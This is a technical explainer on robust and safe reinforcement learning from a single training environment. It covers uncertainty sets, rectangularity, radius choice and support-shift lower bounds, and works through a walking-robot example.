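# Robust and safe reinforcement learning from a single training environment: what can be guaranteed, and on what assumptions

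## What the guarantee says and what training in one environment allows

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers often train the agent in one environment and use it in another that behaves somewhat differently. The training environment may be a simulator with imperfect physics, or a real machine that later wears down or carries an unexpected load. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists health care, inventory control and autonomous driving as areas in which it is difficult, costly or even infeasible to collect data in the environment where the agent will be used.

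Robust reinforcement learning deals with this gap by fixing a set of environments in advance and looking for behaviour that works acceptably in all of them. This is harder when all the data come from a single environment. What an engineer can guarantee then depends on exactly how the guarantee is worded and on what the learner is allowed to do to the environment during training.

### The robust problem

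The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition model P that gives the probability of each next state after an action in a state. What comes next depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Because a run may go on forever, later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

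Suppose, with invented numbers, that a walking robot has only two states, Upright and Fallen. From Upright, it can take a long stride, worth 2 points, or a short one, worth 1. With the torso it carries in training, one long stride in ten ends in a fall, and short strides never do. A fallen robot stays down and earns nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.9. If the robot always takes long strides, its value from Upright satisfies V = 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, where one 0.9 is the discount and the other is the chance of staying upright, so V is about 10.5. If it always takes short strides, V = 1 + 0.9 × V, so V is 10, which is slightly worse.

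The general form of this reasoning is the Bellman equation. The best achievable value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }, with s′ distributed according to P(s, a).

Suppose someone fits a heavier torso after training. The engineer does not know how heavy it will be, but judges that long strides will fail at most 20 percent of the time and short ones at most 2 percent. The uncertainty set U contains all transition models within those limits. The robust value of a policy is its expected total reward under the worst model in U. This is about 7.1 for long strides and about 8.5 for short ones, so the policy that was best in training is now the wrong one to use.

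The robust Bellman operator computes such values. In the compact form that *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) uses, it differs from the ordinary equation by one inserted minimum:

TV(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of E[V(s′)] }, where s′ is drawn from p.

We start with any guess for V and apply T repeatedly. For the robot, starting from zero, the long stride looks better for the first seven sweeps, while the estimates still cover only a few future steps. From the eighth sweep on, the short stride looks better, and the estimates rise towards 8.5.

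Repeated application of T must converge because T is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most d in every state. Under any one transition model, their expected next values also differ by at most d, since averaging cannot enlarge the largest difference. Taking the minimum over models cannot enlarge it either. The model that is worst for W gives V an expected value at most d above W's minimum, so V's minimum is also at most d above W's, and the same argument works with V and W swapped. Taking the maximum over actions preserves the bound in the same way, and the discount multiplies it by γ, so after one application of T the guesses differ by at most γd. T therefore has exactly one fixed point, and each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ.

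The proof does not show that the fixed point is the robust value. For that, the set must be rectangular, meaning that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. Suppose a heavy torso makes the robot fall going uphill and a light one makes it fall going downhill. A rectangular set has to include an impossible robot whose torso is heavy on the way up and light on the way down. The worst-case return over that set is therefore a lower bound on the real one, which is pessimistic but errs on the safe side. Without rectangularity, Grand-Clément shows that, for general convex sets, deciding whether the worst-case return of one fixed policy falls below a given number can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) says that contractive robust Bellman operators do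 not exist for such sets. Grand-Clément's version is more careful, saying that the operator still contracts but its fixed point may no longer be the robust value.

The torso's unknown weight may stay fixed or change from step to step. Nilim and El Ghaoui found in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that this does not affect the best worst-case value in discounted problems without a final step. In discounted problems that stop after a fixed number of steps, the two cases can give different values, but the difference shrinks geometrically as the number of steps grows.

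Safety enters through a second running total. Each step carries a cost as well as a reward, and a budget B caps the expected discounted cost. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, start from the robust version of this problem, which earlier authors had proposed:

maximise, over policies π, the minimum over p in U of reward(π, p), subject to: the maximum over p in U of cost(π, p) is at most B.

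The worst case is taken separately for the reward and the cost, so the two may come from different models. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 on each stride where it falls. Long strides then have an expected discounted cost of 0.53 in training and 0.71 in the worst case, so they meet a budget of 0.6 in the training environment but not across the whole set of models. Short strides never exceed 0.17. Because the budget limits the average cost, a policy can meet it and still let the robot fall on some runs. The budget also applies only when the trained policy is in use. Queeney and colleagues leave the problem of preventing falls during training, known as safe exploration, to other methods.

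### What more data can remove

The idea of planning against a set of transition models goes back to at least 1973, but the theory in use today comes from two groups working in parallel. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proved the robust Bellman equation and took the notion of rectangularity from economics. Its journal version (Iyengar, 2005) came out in the same year as *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). Both papers are about planning, where the planner starts with the training model and the set around it and computes a policy without exploring. For well-chosen sets, this takes little more computation than ordinary planning.

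Both groups were concerned with estimation error. Transition probabilities estimated from historical records will be somewhat wrong, and the resulting policy can be quite sensitive to the errors. So the analyst draws a confidence region around the estimates and plans for the worst model inside it. The guarantee is then that if the region contains the true model with 95 percent probability, the robust policy achieves at least its computed worst-case value with at least 95 percent probability (Grand-Clément sets the proof as an exercise).

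A heavier torso is a different problem. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate three things that the word "uncertainty" tends to lump together:

- Randomness within one environment. The same robot on the same floor slips on some strides and not on others. Even perfect knowledge of P leaves this in place.
- Estimation error. After 100 long strides and 10 falls, the estimated fall rate of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.03. After 10,000 strides the standard error is 0.003.
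- Model uncertainty, which is not knowing the transition model the policy will meet in use. Ten thousand strides with the training torso contain no information about what the robot will carry next year.

The same operator handles estimation error and model uncertainty, which is probably why papers switch between them. But the radius σ, the size of the set, means something different in each case. For estimation error, the set is a confidence region computed from the data, and it shrinks as the data grow. A radius meant to cover changed environments is a judgement about the world, and it has no confidence level unless someone supplies a probability for the change itself. If the set in a claim shrinks to a point with enough training data, the claim does not cover a changed environment. In practice a learner faces both problems, since it must estimate the centre of the set from finite data and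 then allow for a radius around that estimate.

Terms for uncertainty differ between papers. Queeney and Benosman use "epistemic" for estimation error, while Lu and colleagues use it for the difference between the training and testing environments. Iyengar follows decision analysis in using "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities and reserving "uncertainty" for random outcomes whose probabilities are known.

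### What the learner may touch

Methods also differ in what they assume the learner can do while collecting data. Roughly from the most access to the least:

| Access | What it allows | For the walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with adjustable parameters | Data from many transition models | Train with fifty different torso weights |
| Generative model | A sampled next state for any state and action the learner names | Ask what follows a long stride from mid-stumble, without having to stumble first |
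| Adversary during runs | Deliberate disturbances in the training environment | Push the robot while it walks |
| Fixed dataset | Recorded transitions and nothing further | Study last month's logs |
| Ordinary runs only | Whatever states the learner's own behaviour reaches | Let the robot walk, and watch |

Single-environment training corresponds to the last row, with no changed parameters, adversary, or resets to chosen states. Learning from a log of ordinary runs fits the same description, except that the learner cannot choose what to try next.

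The order of the table is not strict. In practice, a fixed dataset is often a weaker resource than live runs, but the theorems about fixed datasets assume that the data cover the states the policy will meet in use. Lu and colleagues point out that this assumption removes much of the difficulty. For example, a heavier torso might tip the robot into a deep crouch that the training torso never produces. With a generative model, the learner can sample the next state directly from that crouch. A dataset with good coverage already contains some crouches. A learner restricted to ordinary runs may never see one, however well it explores.

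### Randomised simulators and adversaries

The two best-known practical methods for robustness both require more than ordinary runs. Domain randomization, which means training across many simulated environments with randomly varied parameters, began with images. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, expecting that with enough variety the real world would look like another variation. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They varied only the rendering; later work randomised physical parameters such as mass and friction. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual procedure, in which engineers build a simulator close to the real system, calibrate it against the hardware, and randomise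 it widely enough to cover reality. They then train a policy, often one with memory, to maximise its average value over the simulations.

Domain randomization falls outside single-environment training because its data come from many environments. It also optimises the average over those environments rather than the robust value. Suppose nine in ten simulated robots have the training torso and the tenth has the heaviest one. Long strides then average 10.2 points and short strides 9.8, so the average favours long strides even though their worst case is poorer. Queeney and Benosman grant that domain randomization works well in practice, but object that it carries no robustness guarantee and needs detailed access to a simulator. Some related methods train on the worst of the simulated environments instead of the average, which addresses the problem with averages but still requires that access.

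*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Pinto and colleagues, instead uses adversarial training, treating modelling errors as extra forces acting on the system. A second agent learns to apply these forces where they most reduce the main agent's performance, such as on a balancing cart or the foot of a hopping robot, while the main agent learns to perform its task despite them. The two play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary may learn faster than the main agent and apply disturbances so aggressive that training becomes unstable. Later variants add stability conditions, which require extra tuning, or restrict the adversary to altering the main agent's actions.

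The action-altering variant is a borderline case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that it works without access to the simulator, because the learner corrupts only the command it was about to send. It could run on a single real robot with no additional equipment, but the deliberate corruption still breaks the condition that runs be ordinary. It also covers a narrower kind of change, since a wrong command resembles a faulty motor more than a permanently heavier torso. *Taming the Adversary* makes much the same point about persistent changes in dynamics.

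When an engineer has a fast, accurate simulator and a good idea of what might change, keeping the torso weight fixed would throw away useful information. The case for single-environment training applies when the simulator is poor or missing and the data have to come from a physical system. An engineer cannot increase gravity in a warehouse, and making a real robot fall more often so that it learns about falling can break the robot or hurt someone nearby. Queeney and colleagues rule out both parametric and adversarial methods in that setting. They instead alter the recorded next states after the run is over, which leaves the run itself unchanged. They also object that each of the older methods protects against a particular kind of change, so an engineer who does not know in advance which kind to expect may protect against the wrong one.

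### Three claims that go by the name of guarantee

Papers in this field use "guarantee" for at least two quite different kinds of statement, and readers tend to count good test results as a guarantee too. Using a separate name for each helps.

An *exact theorem* is about the robust problem as written, with its expectations and minima computed exactly. The contraction result above is one, and so is Queeney and colleagues' main theorem. Under that theorem's continuity conditions, and provided that certain optimal solutions exist, the worst case over their uncertainty set equals the value obtained by shifting each observed next state in the right way. They also remark that a policy solving the robust constrained problem stays within its cost budget under every model in the set. This is true by definition, but it applies only to a policy that actually solves the problem. A neural network trained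 for a limited time solves it approximately at best, and the theorem does not quantify the error.

A *finite-data bound* does put a figure on it, for a particular algorithm. Lu and colleagues prove that theirs finds a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best possible after a number of training episodes of order

min{H, 1/σ} · H²SA / ε²,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, where S and A count the states and actions and H is the length of an episode. The proof needs a finite table of states, a specific way of measuring the radius, and a condition that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. (The fallen robot, which earns nothing forever, is that kind of state.) They also bound the robust regret, which is the sum over training episodes of the gap between the best robust value and that of the policy used. The learner never observes this gap, because every episode runs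 in the training environment and the gap refers to the worst one.

Such a bound guarantees only a value within ε of the best robust value, which may itself be poor if the uncertainty set is very wide. The bound also applies only to the algorithm in the proof, not to a deep-learning version of the same idea.

A *test result* comes from running the trained policy in changed environments and recording what happened. Queeney and Benosman's paper contains an exact theorem showing that their method is equivalent to a certain worst-case problem. It also reports experiments that test policies trained in one environment on a range of perturbed versions of it. The paper's "robustness guarantees" refer to the theorem. The experiments test the actual network with all its approximations, which the theorem cannot do, but they cover only the environments the experimenters thought to build. Trying twenty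 torso weights in a simulator gives decent evidence about torso weights in that range but very little about a wet floor, even if the uncertainty set in the theorem was wide enough to include one.

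## Choosing the set of environments the guarantee must cover

An engineer could define the walking robot's uncertainty set by hand with two limits, a failure rate of at most 20 percent for long strides and at most 2 percent for short ones. Nobody can write such limits by hand for thousands of states, so the usual approach is to choose a distance between probability distributions and include every transition model that stays within radius σ of the training model P for every state and action. The choice of distance determines which disturbances the guarantee covers. If it excludes an important disturbance, increasing σ may not add it to the set.

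### Distances between transition models

The total variation distance between two next-state distributions p and q, ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|, is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. A radius of 0.1 lets up to a tenth of the probability move to any other states. This works well for rare, drastic faults, such as a motor that cuts out on one stride in ten, but poorly for small, persistent shifts. If a simulator always puts the foot down at one exact point and the real foot always lands a centimetre to the left, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible.

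The R-contamination set, which Wang and Zou (2021) took from robust statistics in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, is closely related to the total variation set. With probability 1 − σ the next state follows the training model P, and with probability σ it comes from any distribution (the paper writes R for σ). Every such mixture lies within total variation σ of P, but not every distribution within that distance is such a mixture. A total variation set allows all of the removed probability to come from the best outcomes, whereas contamination scales down every outcome's probability by the same factor before adding the arbitrary distribution. The contamination set is therefore smaller, and its worst case is never worse than that of the total variation set. Wang and Zou state the inclusion correctly but then call total variation the less conservative choice, which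 is backwards.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/P(s)), and the chi-squared divergence, Σ (p(s) − P(s))²/P(s), both depend on the ratio of the new probability p(s) to the old probability P(s). They describe changes in how often familiar outcomes occur. Chi-squared increases far more when a rare outcome becomes common. Raising a probability from 0.1 percent to 10 percent gives a KL divergence of about 0.37 and a chi-squared divergence of about 9.8.

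A KL or chi-squared set cannot include a model with a next state that was impossible in training, because the formula then divides by zero and the distance is infinite. This restriction is called absolute continuity. The robot's short strides never fail in training, so a model in which they fail 2 percent of the time lies outside every such set, however large. An engineer using one of these sets would compute a robust value of 10 for short strides, when the heavy torso can bring it down to 8.5. If the simulator is deterministic, the sets contain only the training model.

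The literature defines total variation sets in two ways. Lu and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning with these sets defined the distance through the same general formula as KL, and so required absolute continuity. They define it directly, as above, so that the set includes environments that can reach next states the training environment never reaches. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires absolute continuity in its general definition, but its algorithm uses the total variation formula for the direct version. Two guarantees "in total variation" may therefore cover different environments, depending on which definition each one uses.

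Optimal transport cost is defined using a penalty for changing a next state seen in training into a different one. The cost between two distributions is the smallest average penalty with which one can be turned into the other. If the penalty is distance in metres, a set of radius 0.01 includes a robot whose every footstep lands a centimetre off, and also one whose footsteps land a metre off once in a hundred. The set allows next states that never occurred in training if they are close enough to ones that did. Queeney and colleagues note that the definition also works for deterministic models, and that it reduces to total variation when every change has a penalty of 1.

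Knowledge of the system enters through the function that scores how much a transition has been altered. In their experiments, Queeney and colleagues score movements instead of positions. For each coordinate of the state, they divide the altered change over one step by the recorded change, subtract 1 and square the result, then average over coordinates. If every coordinate moves 20 percent less than it did in training, which seems a fair description of extra load or friction, the score is 0.04. Taken literally, though, the formula gives an infinite score to moving a coordinate that stood exactly still, so the set would exclude a sideways shove to a robot that was walking perfectly straight, whatever the radius.

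### Computing the worst case from training data

A set of this kind contains infinitely many models, and all the data come from one of them. Robust learning is possible because the worst-case expectation can be rewritten as a calculation under P alone. For total variation, the formula is

min over p of E_p[V] = max over η of { η − E_P[(η − V)₊] − σ(η − min V)₊ },

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, V is the value of the next state, and min V is the lowest value of any state.

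Most of the proof takes a few lines. For any number η, η − (η − V)₊ is the smaller of V and η, so V is at least that large. Averaging under any model p in the set gives E_p[V] ≥ η − E_p[(η − V)₊]. The shortfall (η − V)₊ lies between 0 and (η − min V)₊, so moving a share σ of the probability can raise its average by at most σ(η − min V)₊. Every η therefore gives a valid lower bound on the worst case. The largest of these bounds is exact, because the model that moves probability σ from the highest-valued outcomes to the lowest-valued state is in the set and attains it. Lu and colleagues prove the formula in full for the direct definition.

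For example, if three possible next states have training probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 10, 6 and 2, the training average is 7.2. With σ = 0.1, the worst model moves 0.1 of probability from the state worth 10 to the state worth 2, which lowers the average by 0.8 to 6.4. The formula gives the same value. The best η is 10, the average shortfall below 10 is 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.8, and the last term is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the result is 10 − 2.8 − 0.8 = 6.4.

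Now add a fourth state, worth 0, that this action never led to in training. The training average is still 7.2, but the worst model can send its tenth to the new state, and the worst case falls to 6.2. The average in the formula needs only samples from training, while the minimum runs over all states, including any that the learner has never visited. Someone who takes the minimum over visited states gets 6.4, which is not a valid lower bound if the new environment can reach the fourth state. (Ordinary runs may never reveal that state's value, and this turns out to limit what one environment can teach.)

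The other sets have formulas of their own. R-contamination has the simplest, (1 − σ)E_P[V] + σ min V. When the lowest value is zero, as for the fallen robot, this is the same as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − σ), so the robust policy is an ordinary one with less patience. For KL the worst case is

max over ν > 0 of { −ν ln E_P[exp(−V/ν)] − νσ },

again an expectation under P and a search over one number. The worst model multiplies each training probability by exp(−V/ν) and rescales, so that bad outcomes gain weight smoothly. For chi-squared and a small radius, the worst case is the mean minus the square root of σ times the variance. For transport sets, the counterpart is to shift each recorded next state. The table applies all five to the example, with the states for the transport row standing in a line, one step apart, and a price equal to the number of steps.

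| Set, with radius 0.1 | Worst case | After adding the unseen state worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| R-contamination | 6.68 | 6.48 |
| Total variation | 6.40 | 6.20 |
| Chi-squared | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 5.76 | 5.76 |

The rows should not be read as ranking the sets by caution, because a radius of 0.1 means something different in each. For example, a standard inequality shows that the KL set of radius 0.1 lies inside a total variation set of radius about 0.22. The transport figure happens not to change because the new state is farther away than the worst of the old ones, and moving probability there lowers the value less per unit of distance. If the new state were right next to the best state, the worst-case value would fall.

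One tempting shortcut is to sample several next states and take the lowest value. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, show that this breaks the KL limit. Putting all the probability on one of m equally likely samples is a divergence of ln m, or about 2.3 for ten samples, so the shortcut is legitimate only at a radius at least that large. With continuous states the true divergence is infinite. (Their own method trains on an ensemble of environments with varied physics, so it falls outside single-environment training.)

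### What rectangularity buys and what it costs

Each of these formulas deals with one state and one action, and rectangularity lets us chain them together. Grand-Clément explains that, under rectangularity, finding the worst transition model for a fixed policy is itself an ordinary Markov decision process, in which an opponent's actions are transition models chosen to hurt the policy. Dynamic programming solves it, and there is always a best policy that picks one definite action in each state and needs no memory. Grand-Clément also shows that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that guarantees these properties.

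Replacing a set of models with its rectangular extension can make the worst case worse, because it in effect lets the opponent change models between steps. Grand-Clément proves that if the opponent may choose a new model from the original set at every step, after seeing the state and the action, the worst case is the same as over the rectangular extension. For a family of torso weights, using the extension amounts to letting the torso change weight at every step. The earlier result that fixed and changing torso weights give the same value holds only for sets that are already rectangular.

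The resulting loss depends on the problem and can be total. One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a machine with two buttons. One button gives a point on the next step and the other gives nothing, but it is not known which is which. The machine then resets. With a discount factor of 0.9, someone who always pressed the right button would earn a discounted total of 4.74 points.

- If the wiring is fixed, the player can press a button at random, see what happens, and press the right one ever after. This guarantees 4.29.
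- If the opponent may rewire the machine before every press, but must leave exactly one button live, the best the player can do is toss a coin each time, for 2.37.
- If the opponent may set each button separately, which is what rectangularity over states and actions means, both buttons are dead and the guarantee is 0.

Much of the loss comes from ruling out learning during use. A torso keeps its weight for a whole run, so a policy with memory could infer it from the first few strides and adjust. A rectangular guarantee does not account for this. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's remark that a policy that treats every visit to a state alike need not be the best against an opponent who has to stick to one model.

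There are still good reasons to assume rectangularity, besides its erring on the safe side. Some disturbances, such as gusts of wind and patches of slippery floor, do vary from step to step. And to specify a tighter set, the engineer has to know how the torso's weight affects the transitions in every state, which is close to having the adjustable simulator that single-environment training does without. An engineer with only one environment to learn from often lacks that knowledge and has to use a rectangular set.

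### Weaker assumptions and their price

The mildest relaxation, called s-rectangularity, still lets the opponent choose separately in each state but makes it choose before seeing the action. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues for it with the example of a warehouse, where customers' demand hardly depends on how much the manager has just ordered. Under the sa-rectangularity used so far, the opponent can make demand low whenever the order is large and high whenever it is small, but with s-rectangularity it has to pick one distribution of demand for all orders.

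Dynamic programming still works after this change, but each update is harder to compute because it requires solving a small game over randomised actions instead of trying the actions one by one. The best policy may also have to randomise. In a two-state problem from Grand-Clément, the only optimal policy chooses its first action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73. If the set is also not convex, the best policy may need memory, as the player of the two-button machine does when the wiring is fixed.

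Another relaxation makes every next-state distribution a weighted average of the same few basic distributions. The weights are fixed, and the opponent chooses each basic distribution separately. One basic distribution could describe slipping, and changing it would affect every state where slipping is possible. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) calls this r-rectangularity and counts it among the structures that dynamic programming can handle. The engineer has to supply the weights, which again requires knowledge of the physics.

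Beyond that, the NP-hardness of general sets becomes a serious obstacle, and the same paper notes that approximating the worst case does not remove it. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* studies a case in between, where the opponent has one budget for all states. The known hardness proof relies on sets with many linear constraints, so it does not directly apply to a set with one.

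*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) describes rectangular sets as very conservative in practice. It cites a result that, with enough data, the smallest confidence regions for an estimated transition model are non-rectangular ellipsoids, but it reports that no practical deep-learning method exists for learning robust policies over non-rectangular sets. As a compromise, it uses an opponent whose disturbances are linked over time, so the physics cannot change arbitrarily from one step to the next. That opponent acts during training, so someone who can collect only ordinary runs cannot use the method.

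### Picking the radius

Engineers often know how far physical parameters can change. Awad, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information*, give friction coefficients, actuator gains and payload mass as examples, and note that such limits can be converted into a radius if the transition probabilities change at a bounded rate with the parameter. Suppose tests on similar machines suggest that each extra kilogram adds at most 2 percentage points to the failure rate of long strides, and nobody will load more than 5 kilograms. The total variation radius for long strides is then 0.1.

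For short strides, the corresponding figure was 0.02. Most papers use a single radius for every state and action, which works badly for the robot. With σ = 0.1 everywhere, the set includes models in which short strides fail one time in ten. Long strides then have a robust value of 7.1 and short ones only 5.3, so the robust policy returns to long strides. No single total variation radius makes short strides the robust choice. Rectangular sets permit a different radius for each action, and an engineer who knows that some actions are safer than others should set the radii accordingly.

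If the radius is too small, the set can exclude the environment the policy will face. Suppose the radius is σ for long strides and σ/5 for short ones. At σ = 0.01 the robust policy still takes long strides, with a guaranteed value of about 10.05. With the heavy torso, which lies far outside this set, its actual value is 7.1. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only environments in the set.

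People usually say that too wide a set makes the policy overly cautious. Awad and colleagues, for example, say that a set wide enough to cover a distant environment gives pessimistic policies that do badly there. As the robot with one radius for everything shows, too wide a set can also make the policy short-sighted and even reckless. As σ approaches 1, the worst model sends every action to the worst state, so the actions differ only in their immediate reward. Lu and colleagues prove that if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the robust values of any two states under a total variation set differ by at most 1/σ, however long the episode. At σ = 0.1, the values of the best and worst states differ by at most 10, even in an episode of a thousand steps. A task that needs longer planning than this allows needs a smaller radius or a different distance.

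When a few observations from the new environment are available, it may be better to move the centre of the set than to enlarge it. Awad and colleagues estimate the new transition model by maximum likelihood, subject to side information about how it relates to the old one, such as a bound on the distance between them or on the ratio of their probabilities. They then centre the set on this estimate. In the version with the clearest theory, the two environments differ in only d₀ of their parameters. With n observations per state and action, a radius proportional to √(d₀/n) contains the new model with high probability. The constant of proportionality is not given, so the result gives the rate at which the radius should shrink with more data, but not its actual size.

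They also bound the loss in robust value by 4δ/(1 − γ)², where δ is the largest total variation error of the estimate and rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 400δ. Since no value can exceed 10, the bound is uninformative once the error reaches 2.5 percentage points. In experiments on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, adding side information to the new observations clearly improved performance, while a set centred on the old environment and stretched to reach the new one did poorly. However, the limits in the side information came from the true difference between the two environments, which an engineer would not know. The method also needs data from outside the training environment, and it covers one particular new environment with a margin around it.

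Records of past changes can be used to estimate the probability that a given radius will cover the next one. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which is about robust optimisation in general, fits the radius to a high quantile of past forecast errors. Its training objective has one term to stop the radius from growing without limit and another to stop it from collapsing. A company could apply the same idea if it had measured how far the dynamics of twenty earlier robots drifted from their training models. Setting the radius to the second-largest drift would cover 19 of the 20 robots, or 95 percent. That figure applies to the next robot only if it resembles the earlier ones.

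Without such records, engineers can train at several radii and compare the policies and their values in the training environment. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the radius a robustness budget. With the robot's radii in the ratio of five to one, the policy switches from long strides to short ones at σ ≈ 0.019 and keeps the short strides at every larger σ. The switch lowers the training value from 10.5 to 10. An engineer who is unsure whether σ should be 0.05 or 0.15 would get the same policy either way, although the guaranteed value would differ. Comparing policies in the training environment alone cannot show which radius is large enough.

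## Checking whether one environment holds enough information

The worst-case formula for a total variation set includes the lowest value of any state, which may be impossible to learn from ordinary runs. This difficulty is called support shift, and it arises when the deployment environment reaches states that training never or almost never reaches. Support shift is sometimes harmless, but in other cases no algorithm can overcome it, so an engineer should find out which case applies before choosing an algorithm.

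### A choice that training never reveals

Lu and colleagues built a very small example of the harmful case. A good state pays 1 point per step and a bad state pays nothing. Each episode starts in the good state and lasts three steps. In training, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state, one action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. The problem has two versions, which differ only in which action is better. The bad state is like lying on the ground for a robot that has two ways of getting up but has never fallen in training.

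Take p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and a total variation radius σ = 0.2. The robust values follow by working backwards:

- At step 3, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0.
- At step 2, the worst model moves 0.2 of the probability to the bad state. The good state is then worth 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The bad state is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 with the right action and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 with the wrong one.
- At step 1, the good state is worth 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 2.58 if the policy has the right action for the bad state, and 2.50 if it has the wrong one.

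The learner therefore loses 0.08 per episode by choosing the wrong action. Since training never enters the bad state, both versions produce the same data, and the learner must behave the same way in both. If it picks the first action with probability x, it loses 0.08(1 − x) in the version where that action is right and 0.08x in the other. These losses add up to 0.08, so the expected loss is at least 0.04 in at least one version. This holds for every episode, regardless of how many came before it or how the learner explores. Over K episodes, the robust regret in one of the two versions is at least σ(p − q)K/2.

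For longer episodes, Lu and colleagues join H copies of the problem end to end. The first step of each copy gives a reward of 1 and leads to the good state regardless of where the previous copy ended, so the losses add up. This gives a lower bound of Ω(σHK), meaning at least some constant times σHK. With the numbers above, a 300-step episode made of 100 copies has a best robust value of 258, and the expected loss is at least 4 in every episode. This minimum loss is under 2 percent of the best value, but it does not shrink with more episodes.

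A generative model removes the obstacle, as does a fixed dataset that covers the bad state. With a generative model, twenty queries of each action in the bad state would be enough to distinguish 0.9 from 0.5 more than 99 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues cite methods that efficiently solve every problem with a rectangular total variation set using either source, so the difficulty comes from how the data are collected, not from the robust problem itself.

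Being able to reach the bad state in training barely helps if training almost never reaches it. Lu and colleagues consider a variant in which the good state leads to the bad one with probability 2^(−H). In 30-step episodes, that is about one step in a billion, or one visit every 36 million episodes, which would take about 68 years at a minute per episode. Such a state would hardly matter in ordinary reinforcement learning, because its effect on the value is as small as its probability, but the robust value can give it a weight of σ at every step.

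### When the worst state is worth nothing

The example depends on the bad state being recoverable. If the robot could get no reward after a fall whatever it did, there would be no right action to learn. Two conditions in the literature use this. The first is that there are fail states, which give no reward and, in training, lead only to other fail states. The second, vanishing minimal value, is weaker. Lu and colleagues introduced it, and it requires that the lowest optimal robust value of any state be zero and that episodes start in a state with a higher value.

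The second condition is weaker, as shown by a state that gives no reward but leads to a rewarding state with probability exactly σ. It is not a fail state, since the agent sometimes leaves it during training. But the worst model can reduce that probability to zero, so the state's robust value is zero.

Knowing that the lowest value is zero helps in two ways. First, it fills the gap in the formula, which becomes

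min over p of E_p[V] = max over η of { (1 − σ)η − E_P[(η − V)₊] },

and training samples are enough to estimate everything on the right. Second, it removes the choice. Rewards in this theory are never negative, so if the best policy earns zero from some state in the worst case, every policy does. Without this second effect, the number alone would not be enough. In the two-state problem, someone could tell the learner that the bad state is worth 0.7 at step 2, and it would still not know which action earns the 0.7.

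The three-state example from the discussion of distances, where the unseen fourth state is worth 0 and the radius is 0.1, illustrates this. We can compare the total variation set with one in which no next state may be more than 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as likely as in training.

| Value of next state | Training | Worst case, ratio at most 1.11 | Worst case, total variation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.4 |
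| 6 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 0 (never seen) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected value | 7.2 | 6.889 | 6.2 |

Each value in the last column is 0.9 times the value in the column before it (for example, 0.9 × 6.889 = 6.2), because the remaining tenth of the probability goes to the worthless state. Lu and colleagues prove that whenever the lowest value is zero, the total variation worst case equals 1 − σ times the worst case over models whose probabilities are at most 1/(1 − σ) times those in training. Those models can reach only states that training can reach.

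He and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They assume fail states and a total variation set, and show that the worst model never makes a state with positive value more likely than it was in training. If it did, moving the extra probability to a fail state would lower the expected value, giving a worse model in the same set. States that are rare in training therefore stay rare in the worst case, except for fail states, where the agent's actions don't matter.

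Under vanishing minimal value, Lu and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of episodes that scales with the radius, the horizon and the numbers of states and actions in the same way as the best possible count with a generative model, up to logarithmic factors. So in these problems, a learner restricted to ordinary runs needs little more data than one with a generative model.

### Which tasks qualify

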